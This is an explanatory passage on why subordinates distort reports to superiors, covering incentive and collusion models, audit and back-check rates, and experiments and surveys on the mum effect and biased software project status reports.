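*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know some number, such as the months a project still needs, and has a rough estimate. An employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward careful work only by paying more when the two estimates are close. This encourages effort, since both estimates tend towards the truth. But the employee can also earn the reward by finding out the boss's estimate and reporting a number close to it.

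Suppose the team leader's own work suggests six months, but the leader hears through office gossip that the director expects two. If both are equally good guides to the director's estimate, a report of four months will be closest to that estimate on average. The director then takes the report as partial confirmation of an estimate that helped to produce it. Paying employees for agreeing with one another similarly tempts them to compare notes.

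The boss could remove the temptation to shade reports by paying a flat wage, but could then no longer reward effort. Prendergast shows that firms may still give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can itself create yes men, and that firms may respond to favouritism by making pay less sensitive to performance.

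The post on Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to the model, which implies that a boss should hide any opinion until the employee has reported. In practice, bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who may take disagreement between a manager and the staff as a sign that the manager is incompetent. A director in that position wants the team leader to agree, and so makes the desired answer clear beforehand. If so, the minister should be wary of treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

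### Paying for early warnings

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model an agent who learns partway through a project that it will probably fail. They find that an agent who warns of failure early should be paid less than one who succeeds, but more than one who fails without warning.

Suppose the director chooses whether to work hard or slack off, and working hard takes effort that the director values at $3,200. The director then privately learns whether the project is strong (an 80% chance of success), weak (a 40% chance), or hopeless.

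| | Strong | Weak | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hard work | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After slack work | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Hard work raises the overall chance of success from 24% to 56%, so a $10,000 bonus for success is just enough to make it worthwhile. The minister expects to pay $5,600.

The minister doesn't have to pay the director extra for early warning if the minister uses it only to prepare, for example by keeping the old licence system available. The director's bonus still depends on whether the project succeeds, so the director loses nothing by admitting that the project looks weak.

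Cancelling a project is different because nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. A director with a hopeless project has no chance of a bonus and will admit the truth without being paid. But a director with a weak project can keep a 40% chance of the bonus by staying quiet, so the minister must pay at least 40% of the bonus for a warning. Directors with hopeless projects will claim that payment too, and slack work produces more hopeless projects. To keep hard work worthwhile, the minister has to raise the bonus to $20,000 and pay $8,000 for a warning, which raises the expected pay to $12,800.

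The minister does better to let the weak projects run and cancel only the hopeless ones, unless each weak project would lose more than $36,000 on average before pay. Levitt and Snyder conclude more generally that the principal should commit in advance to continue some projects that are expected to lose money. That promise is hard to keep, because a minister who hears that a project is weak will want to cancel it, and directors who expect this will keep quiet. A principal who cannot commit may do best to stop seeking early warnings.

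The mum effect, which psychologists have studied in experiments, and the prospect of dismissal would presumably make subordinates even more reluctant to warn their superiors. In *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (Sun, 2019), an agent can pay to hide bad news from an evaluator, and does so only when this would significantly prolong the agent's time in the job. If a single piece of bad news would prove the agent incompetent, the agent always hides it while the evaluator's opinion is high, and may stop once that opinion has fallen far enough. The possibility of hiding bad news hurts competent agents as well as the evaluator, because it makes a clean record weak evidence of competence.

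## Models of collusion and the cost of checking

In the models so far, each subordinate decides alone what to report. But supervisors usually work alongside the people they report on and can agree with them on what to hide. A principal who depends on a supervisor then needs a way to check the supervisor too.

### An engineer and a worker

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Only the agent produces anything. The supervisor's job is to find out how well the agent works and tell the principal. In the main example, a worker makes pieces that may be faulty, and an engineer takes a sample and counts the faulty ones. The principal sees the delivery but cannot base anyone's pay on the true quality of the pieces. The engineer can understate the number of faults, for example by forging evidence, but cannot overstate it, because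 the worker would challenge the report.

If the engineer and the worker make no side deals, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and a tiny reward for each reported fault would make honesty strictly better. The principal can reduce the worker's pay for each reported fault, so the worker has as much reason to be careful as if the principal had inspected the sample in person.

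Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. If each reported fault costs the worker $10 and the engineer finds five, an honest report costs the worker $50. The worker can offer the engineer $20 to report none, and both would gain. If the principal paid the engineer $6 for each reported fault, the pair would still gain $4 by hiding each one. If the principal paid $15, they would report every fault, but they would also gain $5 from each, so they would both have a reason to produce more. Tirole proves that in this example no payment scheme gets both useful reports and careful work, so the principal is better off not hiring the engineer.

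The result is this extreme because the principal sees only the delivery. If customers' complaints later give some indication of quality, the principal can tie the engineer's pay to them. An engineer who did not mind risk could even pay the principal a fixed sum and keep all the profit, and would then want the worker to be careful. Tirole thinks most real supervisors are too risk-averse for this.

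The principal can also make collusion less tempting by reducing what each fault costs the worker. If each fault cost only $2, the worker would have less reason to bribe the engineer, but also less reason to be careful. Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, a review of the economic research, explains that the possibility of collusion rules out some of the stronger incentive schemes.

### Hidden transfers

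A hidden transfer is any benefit that passes between the supervisor and the agent and that the principal cannot observe, or cannot use to prove a deal. It is seldom money, because a discovered bribe is good evidence of collusion. Workers can do a foreman a favour by not striking, or by not complaining to the foreman's superiors. A defence contractor can later hire an official who dealt with it, and can always say that it did so for the official's talent. Tirole also counts affection and respect. The supervisor can do the agent favours too, as when an official renews the contract of a company that has done poor work.

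No court will enforce such a bargain, so it usually depends on the two people continuing to deal with each other. The worker knows roughly how careful the work was and can easily tell whether the engineer has kept the bargain, but the principal would need a long series of reports to judge the engineer's loyalty. Senior managers also tend to change jobs more often than their subordinates, so a supervisor has more time to build a relationship with the people below than with those above.

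Tirole therefore predicts that organisations will keep some working relationships short. Many large firms encourage or require managers to change posts, and in France, corps of civil servants with secure jobs and pay move between organisations. Outside auditors and consultants have little time to exchange favours with the people they assess, but they often have less access to information than insiders do.

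The model also predicts that firms will use impersonal rules. A firm may forbid a foreman to excuse an absent worker, even when only the foreman knows that the excuse is good, because higher levels can easily check whether the foreman has followed a rule that allows no exceptions. For a similar reason, a firm may give a supervisor a fixed sum to divide among the workers. The supervisor then cannot raise everyone's bonus by praising them all, but can still favour friends.

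Tirole himself describes much of the evidence for these predictions as casual. The most detailed evidence comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers and gave their superiors little reliable information. Job rotation has other explanations, such as boredom and the value of learning new skills. The harm from collusion is also hard to measure, because an organisation that fears it may stop asking foremen for reports. It then has no false reports to find, but it still loses the information that honest reports would have provided.

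A supervisor can also collude by not inspecting the work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring. Such a supervisor can truthfully report having seen no faults, so the principal would have to check whether the inspection took place as well as the report's contents.

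### Choosing which reports to check

A principal who cannot trust the supervisor can examine some of the work directly. This is expensive, so the principal has to choose which reports to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two people who want to share the risk of one person's uncertain income. The other person can see that income only through an audit, which costs money. The two agree in advance which incomes will lead to an audit and how much one will pay the other in each case.

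Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on income, because the person would report whatever income led to the lowest payment. Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions, the best agreement is a fixed payment with an audit only when income is low. This resembles a loan, where a company either pays what it owes or declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

Suppose a regional licence office owes the ministry $10,000 a month from its fees. The ministry does not need to audit an office that pays in full, because an office gains nothing by pretending to have had a good month. It should audit an office that says it had a bad month and asks to pay less. Likewise, a superior should check the status reports that somebody could gain by faking. These are reports of trouble when a director is asking for more time, and reports of progress when the director's bonus depends on progress.

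Townsend also found that it can be wasteful to audit every such claim. If an office caught lying would lose everything it has, it will be honest even when the ministry audits only some claims, chosen at random. He acknowledged that this was a major criticism of his main result, which assumed that a claim was either certain to be audited or certain not to be. Tax authorities, bank regulators and companies checking their own divisions all use some random audits.

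### How many checks deter a false report

Suppose a worker on the licence project can earn a bonus by reporting a batch of records as tested when it is not. Let *g* be the gain from a false report that nobody catches. If a check exposes it, the worker forfeits the gain and also suffers a penalty *L*. With probability *p* of a check, the worker's expected gain from lying is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*

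An honest report of an untested batch brings nothing. Lying therefore does not pay if

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If the bonus *g* is $1,000 and the penalty *L* is $4,000, the team leader must check at least 20% of the reports. At that rate, the lie has an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $4,000, which average out to zero. A larger penalty allows fewer checks. With the same bonus, checking 10% is enough if the penalty is $9,000, while a $1,000 penalty requires checking 50%.

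If workers report 1,000 batches as tested, the team leader has to check 200 of them. Reports that a batch is still untested bring no bonus and need no check. The workers must not be able to predict which batches the team leader will choose, or they will be honest about those and lie about the rest.

### When the checker takes a bribe

A worker whose lie the team leader has discovered stands to lose 5, the bonus of 1 plus the penalty of 4, and would rather pay any bribe smaller than that. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, assumes that the two settle on half of the amount at stake, so the bribe here would be 2.5. Discovery then costs the worker 2.5 instead of 5, which weakens the deterrent but does not remove it. The team leader would have to check 40% of the reports to make lying unprofitable.

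Splitting the difference may be too optimistic, given Tirole's examples of hidden transfers. If the team leader will keep quiet in return for favours that lower the worker's payoff by only 0.5, the worker still gains by lying even when the team leader checks every batch.

The director could pay the team leader a reward for every false report discovered. In Mishra's model, the reward makes the team leader honest only if it is at least as large as the worker's stake of 5, and a smaller reward just raises the bribe. If all the workers were honest, the team leader would expect to find no false reports and would have no reason to check, so some lying always remains in this model. The team leader would benefit from a reputation for being lazy and corrupt, since this would encourage more workers to lie.

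Another option is the back-check, which researchers have tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The director repeats a random sample of the team leader's checks. Suppose a corrupt team leader whom the director catches forfeits the bribe and also loses *M*, which is 20. The largest bribe the worker would pay is 5, so the same formula gives a back-checking rate of

5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

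The team leader checks 200 of the 1,000 batches and the director re-examines 40 of those. The director can therefore keep both the worker and the team leader honest by re-examining 4% of the reports.

A back-checking rate of 11%, based on a bribe of 2.5, would be too low because in Mishra's model the bribe rises with the penalty that the checker risks. At that rate, the team leader would want at least 2.5 to cover the risk and the worker would pay up to 5, so they could agree on a bribe in between. At 20%, the team leader would want at least 5, so no bribe would be worthwhile for both.

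### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes risk neutrality, meaning that people care only about their average gain or loss. Fewer checks are enough to deter someone who dislikes risk, but more are needed for someone who wrongly expects to get away with lying. People also differ in what they gain from lying. A worker who would gain 3 from a false report, with the same penalty of 4, is honest only if the team leader checks at least 43% of reports. Checking 20% of reports deters only those who would gain 1 or less.

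The penalties must also be enforceable. If the director can do no more to a corrupt team leader than transfer them to a duller post, a loss the team leader values at 5, the director must back-check half of the checks, which means re-examining 10% of the reports. An employer who cannot impose large fines can pay checkers more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they lose more if dismissed. Mishra's review mentions that China's Qing dynasty raised officials' salaries to reduce corruption and called the payments "honesty nourishment". Higher pay works only if bribery is likely enough to be detected. Otherwise, it may lead officials to demand larger bribes.

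Like Townsend's model, the calculation also assumes that checks always find the truth. If every check misses half of the lies, the team leader must check 40% of reports and the director must re-examine 40% of those, or 16% of all reports instead of 4%. If checks find fewer than one in five lies, the worker will lie even when the team leader checks everything.

A back-check can also make an honest supervisor look corrupt. Suppose 10% of the pieces in Tirole's factory are faulty and the engineer samples 20. About 12% of such samples will contain no faulty pieces. A principal who then draws a different sample and finds two faulty pieces may conclude that the engineer lied. To avoid this, the principal should re-examine the same 20 pieces.

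Corrupt checkers can also threaten honest people with a bad report. Tirole rules this out by assuming that the worker can challenge an overstated count. Where the worker cannot do so, Mishra sees a basic conflict between preventing collusion and preventing extortion. For example, rewarding the team leader for every false report they discover makes bribes less attractive but gives them a reason to invent offences. The director should therefore back-check some of the bad reports as well as the clean ones.

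Finally, the director has to keep checking. If the scheme works, nobody lies and the checks find nothing, so they may look like a waste of time. But if the director stops and the others notice, they can gain from lying again.

### Who checks the last checker

If the director is too busy to re-examine 40 batches, someone else must do the back-checks, and that person may take bribes too. *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, by Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra, models this recursive problem. An auditor bargaining over a bribe has to consider that someone may discover it, and that the auditor will then be offering a bribe to that person. A similar regress arises when AI agents monitor other AI agents.

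The possible bribe grows at each level. A team leader who took a bribe of 5 and faces a penalty of 20 would pay the back-checker up to 25 to keep quiet. If the director re-examines 20% of the back-checks, the back-checker stays honest only if the penalty for corruption is at least 100. Penalties must therefore rise from 4 to 20 to 100 to keep the checking rate at 20%. If the back-checker can lose no more than 20, the director must re-examine 56% of the back-checks, or about 22 batches. The additional checker then saves the director a little under half of the work but adds another salary.

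A corrupt back-checker can still deter corruption, even if nobody checks the back-checks. In Mishra's model, the second officer always takes bribes, but paying them makes corruption less profitable for the first officer. If the team leader and the back-checker split the stake of 25 equally, discovery costs the team leader 12.5. Keeping the team leader honest would then require a back-checking rate of 40%, compared with 20% if the back-checker were honest.

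Mishra also considers two officers who separately inspect the same person. An offender will pay less to bribe one of them, because the other may still discover the offence. This arrangement generally leads to less corruption than having one officer watch the other, but the officers duplicate some of each other's work. Mishra assumes that the two do not collude.

Tirole noted that a special police corps for checking the police does not solve everything, and asked, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" In the example, the chain of checkers ends with the director only because the director wants to know the truth. A director who would rather tell the minister that the transfer is complete has little reason to look for untested batches. The minister could re-examine a few batches or judge the director by whether the finished database works, much as the principal in Landa and Le Bihan's model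 relies on the outcome.

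## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can measure the loss at each handover and the bias of each subordinate, which the formal models take as given. The oldest experimental results come from participants who had nothing to gain by changing the message.

### Retelling without a motive

Frederic Bartlett, whose findings Williamson used, described a method called serial reproduction in *Remembering* (1932). It is a written version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story and rewrites it from memory, then the next person reads only that version and does the same. Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale that he gave to English readers. The story became much shorter as it passed along. Odd details, names and numbers dropped out early, and readers tended to replace whatever puzzled them with something more familiar.

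In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied how a spoken description changes as it passes from person to person. One person described a detailed picture to a second, who could not see it and described it to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, a loss Allport and Postman called levelling. The few remaining details took up more of the story, and people often exaggerated them, which Allport and Postman called sharpening. People also altered details to fit their expectations. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while talking to a Black man. In more than half of the chains, somebody moved the razor to the Black man's hand.

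The total loss was the same as if each retelling had kept about 80% of the details, but most of the loss came early. Later tellers had a shorter, simpler story to repeat, so they forgot less.

Someone writing a status report can consult the report they received from the level below, so less should be lost than when people rely on memory. The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying which details are at risk than for estimating how much will be lost. In the licence project, the warning about records from before 1990 combines a number with an exception, and both tend to disappear early in a chain of retellings, while "The transfer works" is short enough to survive many of them.

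People can also remember more of what their audience wants to hear. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an experiment by Schramm and Danielson (1958), who gave people arguments for and against lowering the voting age to prepare a speech for a contest. Some people learned that the contest's sponsor favoured the change, and others that it was opposed. In a test a week later, they remembered more of the arguments that their expected audience would like. Manis and colleagues found a similar effect in a communication chain, where students' summaries of a speech leaned towards their audience's view.

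Relay loss can therefore be biased even when everyone is honest. A team leader who knows that the director hopes to launch in spring may remember the good news better. This would help produce the pattern Downs described, in which the people at the top hear too much of what they already believe.

### The mum effect

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, after "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to know whether people hold back bad news even when they have no relationship with the recipient, no connection with the news and no reward or punishment to expect.

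Each participant came to the laboratory to compare deodorants and overheard that someone called Glen Lester should phone home immediately. Some heard that there was very good news for him, and others very bad news. An actor playing Lester then walked in. Nine participants with good news gave him the whole message at once, compared with two of those with bad news. Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014) explains that if a participant held something back, Lester waited about a minute and then said he was anxious about the call. By the end, 82% of the participants with good news had told him it was good, but only 26% of those with bad news had told him it was bad.

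Of the 36 participants, 35 told Lester that there was a message. Most of those with bad news left out what kind of news it was but did not lie. They had understood their role, since participants in both conditions reported in a questionnaire that they felt equally responsible for passing the message on.

The sample was small, but other researchers have found the same reluctance to pass on bad news in different settings. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt as if someone had lost them. Finders sent on more cards with favourable messages than with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders never met the recipient, so fear of an awkward conversation cannot be the whole explanation.

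Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, discusses whether people hesitate because they dislike upsetting the recipient or because they worry about seeming callous. Bond and Anderson (1987) tested these explanations by asking participants to tell someone the result of an intelligence test. Participants hesitated longest over a failing score, but only if they believed the other person could see them. Otherwise, they gave bad results about as quickly as good ones, which suggests that they cared mostly about how they came across.

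The first of Dibble's own experiments involved 165 pairs of women, some of them friends and some strangers. One woman in each pair took a bogus test of social perception, and the other delivered a score that the experimenter had secretly chosen. Women delivering a low score waited longer before speaking, with no clear difference between friends and strangers. An experiment with 114 people added a medium score. The delay rose steadily as scores went from high to medium to low, so people seem eager to share good news as well as slow to share bad news. If the same happens at work, good reports will tend to arrive first, and a minister who acts on the earliest replies will think things are going better than they are.

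Messengers have some reason to worry that people will dislike them for delivering bad news. The British Psychological Society describes 11 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard University. In the first, participants could win $2 if an assistant drew the right number from a hat. A second assistant then read out the result. Participants disliked the second assistant for announcing a loss, even though this person had not influenced the draw.

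Writing may make bad news easier to deliver. Sussman and Sproull (1999) found that people delivered bad news more fully and with less distortion by email. But Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found no such benefit when the recipient asked for the news. The 309 students in the analysis imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text or by email. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed, whichever way the friend asked. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame.

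A principal who requests a status report also starts the exchange, so this experiment may be the closer comparison. But people probably worry less about upsetting a director than about upsetting a close friend, and more about what the director will think of them.

### Scenarios about software projects

Telling a stranger about a phone call is very different from telling a director that a project is in trouble. Researchers in information systems have used role-play to get closer to the workplace, asking participants to rate how willing they would be to tell the boss about a troubled software project.

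Most of these experiments use a model from research on whistle-blowing, in which a person who notices a problem first judges whether someone should report it, and then whether they are personally responsible for doing so. The more responsible they feel, the more willing they are to report it.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage a project's failure would do if nobody spoke up, and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. In 2004, Keil and other researchers studied the effects of the organisation's climate and how much less managers knew than staff. Park (2007) reports in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* that the 2001 model explained 24% of the variation in participants' willingness to report, and the 2004 model 38%. Both models include participants' own ratings of their duty to report, so the percentages do not show the effect of the experimenters' changes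 alone.

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, examined fault and urgency. An earlier version in Park's dissertation analysed the answers of 159 undergraduates with an average of 2.6 years' work experience. They read that they were joining two parts of a program and had found major defects in one. The faulty part was either their own work or came from an outside supplier whose contract made it responsible for any delay. The customer expected the program in either one month or twelve. All the participants read that they could lose their job if they turned out to be responsible for a delay.

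Participants were more willing to report the defects when they could blame the supplier. The effect was partly direct and partly due to a stronger feeling that somebody ought to report the problem. In total, a one-standard-deviation increase in how easily participants could show that they were not at fault raised their willingness to report by about 0.26 standard deviations. Urgency had only an indirect effect, of about 0.12 standard deviations.

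Culture may also matter. In a 2007 experiment by Keil and others, the chance to shift blame made US participants significantly more willing to report bad news, but its effect on South Korean participants was not statistically significant. This contrast is limited evidence of a cultural difference, because an effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the groups hardly differ. Park also criticised the experiment for not clearly varying who was at fault.

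If these results carry over to real projects, managers will hear about a supplier's mistakes sooner than about their own staff's. Park and colleagues add that this holds only if the supplier cannot hide the problem. In the licence project, the minister might learn quickly that a contractor's scanner had failed, but only much later that the ministry's own script had corrupted the records.

Another of Park's experiments concerned a newly discovered bug in either a machine for treating cancer or a program for investing people's savings. In one version, the bug would kill or bankrupt 99% of the people affected by the software, and in another, one in a billion. Participants who expected more harm were more willing to report the bug, with a correlation of 0.57. Their general willingness to talk to people made no clear difference, so hiring talkative staff is unlikely to solve the problem. A third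 experiment found that a company's policies, its managers' behaviour and demographic differences between staff and top managers could all contribute to a "climate of silence", which made participants less willing to report.

These answers probably overstate how often people would speak up, because participants only had to imagine doing it. In the scenarios about the bug, the boss disliked hearing about bugs, the company had dismissed people for reporting them, and nobody else would ever find out. Participants still rated their likelihood of reporting it immediately at 5.55 out of 7 on average. The situations are too different for a direct comparison, but Rosen and Tesser's participants risked nothing, and about three-quarters of those with bad news never said that it was bad.

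How reluctant people feel is also an unreliable guide to what they will do. In Dibble's exam scenario, whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53% of the variation in reluctance but only 11% of the variation in how likely participants thought they were to tell their friend. Many would presumably have felt uncomfortable and told the friend anyway.

The scenarios also leave out options. Park points out that a real team member could work overtime to fix the defects, ask a colleague or the supplier for help, or report the problem to someone other than the boss. If people try to fix a problem before anyone notices, a project can fall behind without any false reports. Role-play is therefore better for identifying what makes people more or less willing to report than for estimating how often they do.

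### More superiors to check the work

These experiments involve one messenger and one recipient. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied how a manager's willingness to pass information up changes as the number of superiors increases. Two fields had made opposite predictions about this.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of choosing among ideas. In a hierarchy, an idea goes ahead only if each manager in turn approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, any one manager can approve it. If every manager approves 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, a hierarchy of two managers accepts 64% of the good ideas and 4% of the bad ones, while a polyarchy of two accepts 96% and 36%. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good ideas (errors of omission), and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones (errors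 of commission).

A middle manager who knows that a superior will recheck ideas can be more lenient. If the manager passes on 95% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones, and the superior is as strict as before, 76% of the good ideas and 8% of the bad ones are approved. Sah and Stiglitz predicted that middle managers would send more ideas up if more superiors were going to recheck them.

Organisational psychologists expected the opposite. Managers with more superiors may feel more evaluation apprehension, the fear of being criticised for passing on something bad. They may also feel that nothing they send up will make a difference, which Reitzig and Maciejovsky call lack of control.

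The field data came from a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees, which started collecting ideas from its staff online in 2006. A computer system sent each idea to a middle manager, who judged whether it was relevant locally, to the wider company, to both or to neither. The manager and colleagues of the same rank handled the local ideas, while superiors reassessed those for the wider company. Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 of these assessments, controlling for factors such as the idea's subject, the length of its description and whether its author worked in the manager's unit.

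Managers in business units with more hierarchy passed fewer ideas up to their superiors. Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimated that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce that number by roughly 10%. Hierarchy had no visible effect on the same managers' judgements of local relevance, which no superior would review. This makes it less likely that managers in the more hierarchical units were simply harder to please.

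The main weakness is that the company had only three business units, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hierarchy. The analysis adjusts for the units' size, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky rejected several other explanations, including differences in how the units rewarded managers. But other differences between the units, such as their products, could produce the same pattern. Also, the managers were passing on suggestions, and they might treat warnings differently.

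Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran a laboratory experiment with 60 students to separate the possible causes. Each student acted as a middle manager, and a computer played one or two superiors. In every round, the student saw rough estimates of the quality of ten ideas, five of which were good, could find out the exact quality of six, and then chose which ideas to pass up the hierarchy. Everyone earned more when the organisation made fewer mistakes, so they all had the same goal.

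After 20 rounds, each student played another 20 under one of three conditions. One group continued as before. A second group faced a fine of 400 units for passing bad ideas up the hierarchy, which represented evaluation apprehension. The third group paid a fee of 200 units for every idea they passed up the hierarchy, good or bad, which represented lack of control.

| Condition | Average number of ideas passed up | Change when there was a second superior |
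|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5.7 | +0.1 |
| Fine for bad ideas | 5.4 | −0.1 |
| Fee for every idea | 4.4 | −2.0 |

Without a charge, the small increase was in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted but not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot study, engineering and science students from a leading college did pass more ideas up to their superiors when they had more of them, but even these students became more cautious when there was a fine or a fee.

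Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters far more than fear of negative feedback. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two charges were not equally easy to avoid. Students could avoid the fine by testing ideas and sending only the good ones up, but the fee applied to every idea. The first superior, played by the computer, faced the same charges and had little reason to send ideas on to a second superior when there was one. In that case, students who paid the fee were likely paying for ideas that would go no further.

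An administrative fee is also an odd substitute for feeling powerless, and a fine leaves out the embarrassment of criticism. Reitzig and Maciejovsky used money because people's emotional reactions vary so much, and they acknowledge that the real burdens may differ. Still, the result with the fee makes sense outside the laboratory. A team leader may reasonably stop reporting problems if each report takes an afternoon of paperwork and the director never forwards it.

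If adding superiors does make the managers below pass on less, the simple models of relay loss underestimate the loss in tall hierarchies, because in them a new layer doesn't change how much the others pass on. In the example of the red projects, four layers each passed on 80% of warnings, and 41% reached the minister. If adding the fourth layer had also cut the share passed on by each of the other three by a tenth, to 72%, only 30% would have reached the minister. The tenth is a guess, since Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured the reduction only among the first managers to assess each idea.

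## Surveys and interviews inside organisations

In an organisation, the person who receives a report often influences the sender's pay and promotion. Laboratory experiments can only imitate this, so researchers have also asked people about the reports they send to their real superiors. Their answers can be unreliable because people may not notice their own misreporting, or may not admit it.

### Subordinates and their superiors

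One way around this is to question both superiors and subordinates. In 1962, William Read asked managers and their subordinates separately how difficult the subordinate's various problems at work were. He took disagreement as a sign that the subordinate had not kept the superior well informed. Read found that subordinates who were keener on promotion communicated less accurately, while those who trusted their superior communicated more accurately. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) reviews this and other early studies.

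Disagreement between a subordinate and a superior is a rough measure of misreporting, because the subordinate may have described a problem fully but the superior wasn't listening, or the two may have different ideas of what is difficult.

In 1973, Athanassiades treated distortion as a way for subordinates to reach their own goals. In two occupational groups, people distorted information more if they were ambitious or felt insecure, and less if they had more autonomy in their work. Charles O'Reilly found only weak statistical support for the effect of ambition in 1978, and a 1977 study of four organisations also concluded that ambition mattered little. The evidence for trust was much stronger. According to Barndt, trust was strongly associated with open and accurate reporting in all four studies that examined it. But O'Reilly found that even subordinates who trusted their superior were biased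 against passing on unfavourable information.

The link with trust is harder to interpret. A superior who reacts calmly to bad news probably earns both trust and candour. But a subordinate who is hiding something may also become wary of the person who could find out, and one whose work is going well has little reason to distrust the superior or distort reports. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, a later survey of senior civilian employees of the US Army, found no conclusive connection between their inclination to distort bad news and the quality of their relationship with their superior. Relationship quality is not quite the same as trust, but it is close enough to cast some doubt on the older result.

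These correlations don't measure how much information is lost. O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) measured this with a role-play in which participants acted as managers in a personnel department. Independent judges had marked in advance which items of information were important. Participants passed on 73% of all the information and 72% of the important items, so they were no better at keeping the important items than the rest. Boyles and Wicker (1977) found better judgement in a similar exercise about research and development projects. Subordinates passed on 63% of the important items in one experiment and 77% in another, and Barndt's figures imply that they passed on only about a third of the unimportant ones. Still, if three layers in a row each passed on 72% of the important facts, only 37% would reach the top.

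Superiors may not realise how much they are missing. Tourish and Robson (2003) surveyed 146 staff of a health-care organisation, interviewed 15 in detail and held six focus groups. Staff seldom gave senior managers informal feedback, and what they did give was too positive. The managers overestimated how much feedback they received, discouraged criticism, and were unwilling to consider that the feedback might be distorted. The study covered only one organisation, but its findings are a reason not to judge the reliability of reports by asking the people who receive them.

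### Why measured output travels well

In 1978, the management researcher William Ouchi used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to test whether different kinds of control pass equally well from one level of a hierarchy to the next. Unlike Williamson's model of control loss, which treats every kind of instruction alike, Ouchi's study distinguished behaviour control, in which a manager watches how people work, from output control, in which the manager measures what they produce. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, whereas behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depended on local conditions. In the licence project, for instance, a team leader can watch how carefully a worker checks the old records, but the director cannot supervise team leaders in the same way.

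Ouchi studied how managers supervise, not whether their reports are true, but the result suggests that counts should pass up a hierarchy more reliably than impressions. A director can add up the records that five teams have moved and send the minister the total, but can't combine five team leaders' impressions of how careful their workers have been in a comparable way. Numbers disappeared quickly in Bartlett's experiments, but his participants had to rely on memory, and a form with a box for the number largely solves that problem.

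A number can be passed up a hierarchy unchanged and still have been wrong from the start, or count the wrong thing. The minister would receive "two million records moved" exactly as first reported, but would not learn from it that nobody had tested the older records. Ouchi also found that managers use output control when they need legitimate evidence of their performance, which presumably gives them a reason to favour flattering measures. In data from 78 department store companies, larger organisations relied more on output measures. The tallest hierarchies may therefore depend most on reports that are easy to pass on accurately but leave out how people did the work.

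### Project managers on their own reports

The most detailed surveys of status reports concern software projects. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) studied 56 experienced project managers. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), a review of 14 studies, the managers biased 60% of their reports. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of all the reports made the project look better than the manager believed it was.

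An unbiased report can still be wrong, because bias here excludes honest error. The review suggests that pessimists send the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tends to offset their mistakes in judging the project. A manager may also gain from reporting pessimistically, like the team leader in the cheap talk example who wanted a longer extension.

Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith (2009) asked 561 project managers what led them to report selectively. Managers were more likely to do so if they trusted the executive in charge of the project less, or if that executive had more power over them or communicated poorly with them. These three factors had direct effects. Whether the executive understood software development and belonged to the same organisation as the manager had only indirect effects. Selective reporting that made a project look better lowered the quality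 of reporting, and better reporting went with better project performance.

The survey cannot show whether biased reports or poor performance came first. Managers of failing projects have more to hide, so poor performance may cause biased reports as well as result from them. The managers also described the executives, and those whose projects went badly may remember their executives as more overbearing than they really were.

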